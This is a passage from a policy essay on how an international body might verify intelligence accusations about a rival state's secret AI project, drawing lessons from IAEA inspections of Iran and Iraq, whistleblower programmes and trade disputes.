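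Accusers can also abuse the method. Rauf and Kelley warn that the IAEA must not become a "feedback loop" through which intelligence agencies learn whether their information is right. An agency could submit a guess, watch where the inspectors went and learn from the result.

In an AI case, State A could tell inspectors which computers to examine without mentioning the engineer. The inspectors might find the order to remove human supervisors, or records of AI agents designing experiments. A company can delete files more easily than Iran could remove every particle of uranium. But Scher notes that researchers often keep records of their ideas and experiments because they benefit from doing so.

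### Inspectors and spies

*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes inspectors and spies as complementary. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret cheating, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. Acton considers cooperation between them critical to arms control but warns that it creates risks for both.

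Intelligence agencies risk leaks when they share secret evidence. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document that appeared to show Iranian calculations about a nuclear explosion. Officials from a country critical of Iran had leaked it, and Hibbs believes the IAEA had probably already seen it. Carnegie and Carson found that leaks were rare at the organisations they studied, though one official expected a few states to break into some of his organisation's computers. He still found the system useful because it kept everyone else out. That would be of little help to an AI body, because the United States and China are among the states most likely to be accused and also among those best able to hack it.

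The inspectors risk becoming a tool of the states that help them. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had evidence he considered convincing that UN inspectors in Iraq had helped to collect eavesdropping intelligence. According to the report, as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, the United States had used the intelligence in its efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. The Security Council replaced the inspectors' organisation later that year. When the new inspectors arrived in Baghdad, Blix said he could not rule out spies among them, but would order any off the team.

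Even an honest inspection can seem dangerous to the country that allows it. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* reports that Iran called an IAEA report politically motivated and said the report had given impetus to the Israeli and American attacks of 2025. An AI company would also worry that inspectors would learn where it kept its most important computers and how it protected them, which is information a saboteur would need.

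### What a body for AI would need

No international body has the job of testing one government's secret intelligence about another's AI project. At a minimum, such a body would need staff who could tell whether the engineer's schedule made technical sense and whether the company had enough chips to carry it out. Scher suggests a technical body with staff from some of the countries that sign an agreement. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test AI models, but they answer to their own governments. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025 to assess published research, but the panel has no power to investigate an accusation.

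The staff would also need to hear from people inside AI companies. Scher proposes secure, anonymous channels for whistleblowers, with financial rewards and offers of asylum that extend to their families. Scher models the rewards on a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. With such a channel, State A's engineer could go directly to the body, which could question the engineer without relying on State A's account. Rewards may attract people who invent stories, so the staff would have to check what they heard.

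Scher would also let the body interview researchers, perhaps with their home country overseeing the interviews to guard against misconduct. Researchers who feared their own government would probably say little.

The body would have to accept accusations from both rivals and apply the same tests to each. If the United States submitted intelligence about Chinese projects and China submitted nothing, the body could end up serving American policy even if all its findings were accurate. It could partly correct for this by doing its own monitoring and by hearing from whistleblowers from both countries.

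The accused company's secrets would need protection as well. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to disclose its companies' costs on the grounds that competitors might exploit them. Carnegie and Carson note that the EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting real business secrets or hiding a violation. An AI company that refused to show its training code would leave inspectors with the same uncertainty. Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only whether it had found forbidden research. The inspectors would have to make sure that the company had shown the system all the code, and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the system.

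Finally, the body must be free to say that a charge is unproven. If it confirmed every accusation, its confirmation would give State A's ally no reason to change its mind. The IAEA sometimes leaves a question open. In September 2022 it said that it was "not in a position to provide assurance" that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful (AFP, *UN watchdog questions peaceful nature of Iran nuclear programme*, 2022). A hostile government can read such a statement as a finding of guilt, while the accused can read it as an acquittal. The statement would be harder to misuse if the body also listed what it had asked to see and what the accused had refused to show.

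Refusals would matter more for AI than they did for Iran. The IAEA spent years asking Iran about the same few sites, but an AI company could finish its experiment while the body was still negotiating access. Scher therefore proposes international search warrants, possibly approved by a judge the host country has accepted. The chemical weapons treaty already allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, which cannot refuse them, but no member has ever requested one, and no comparable inspection right exists for AI.
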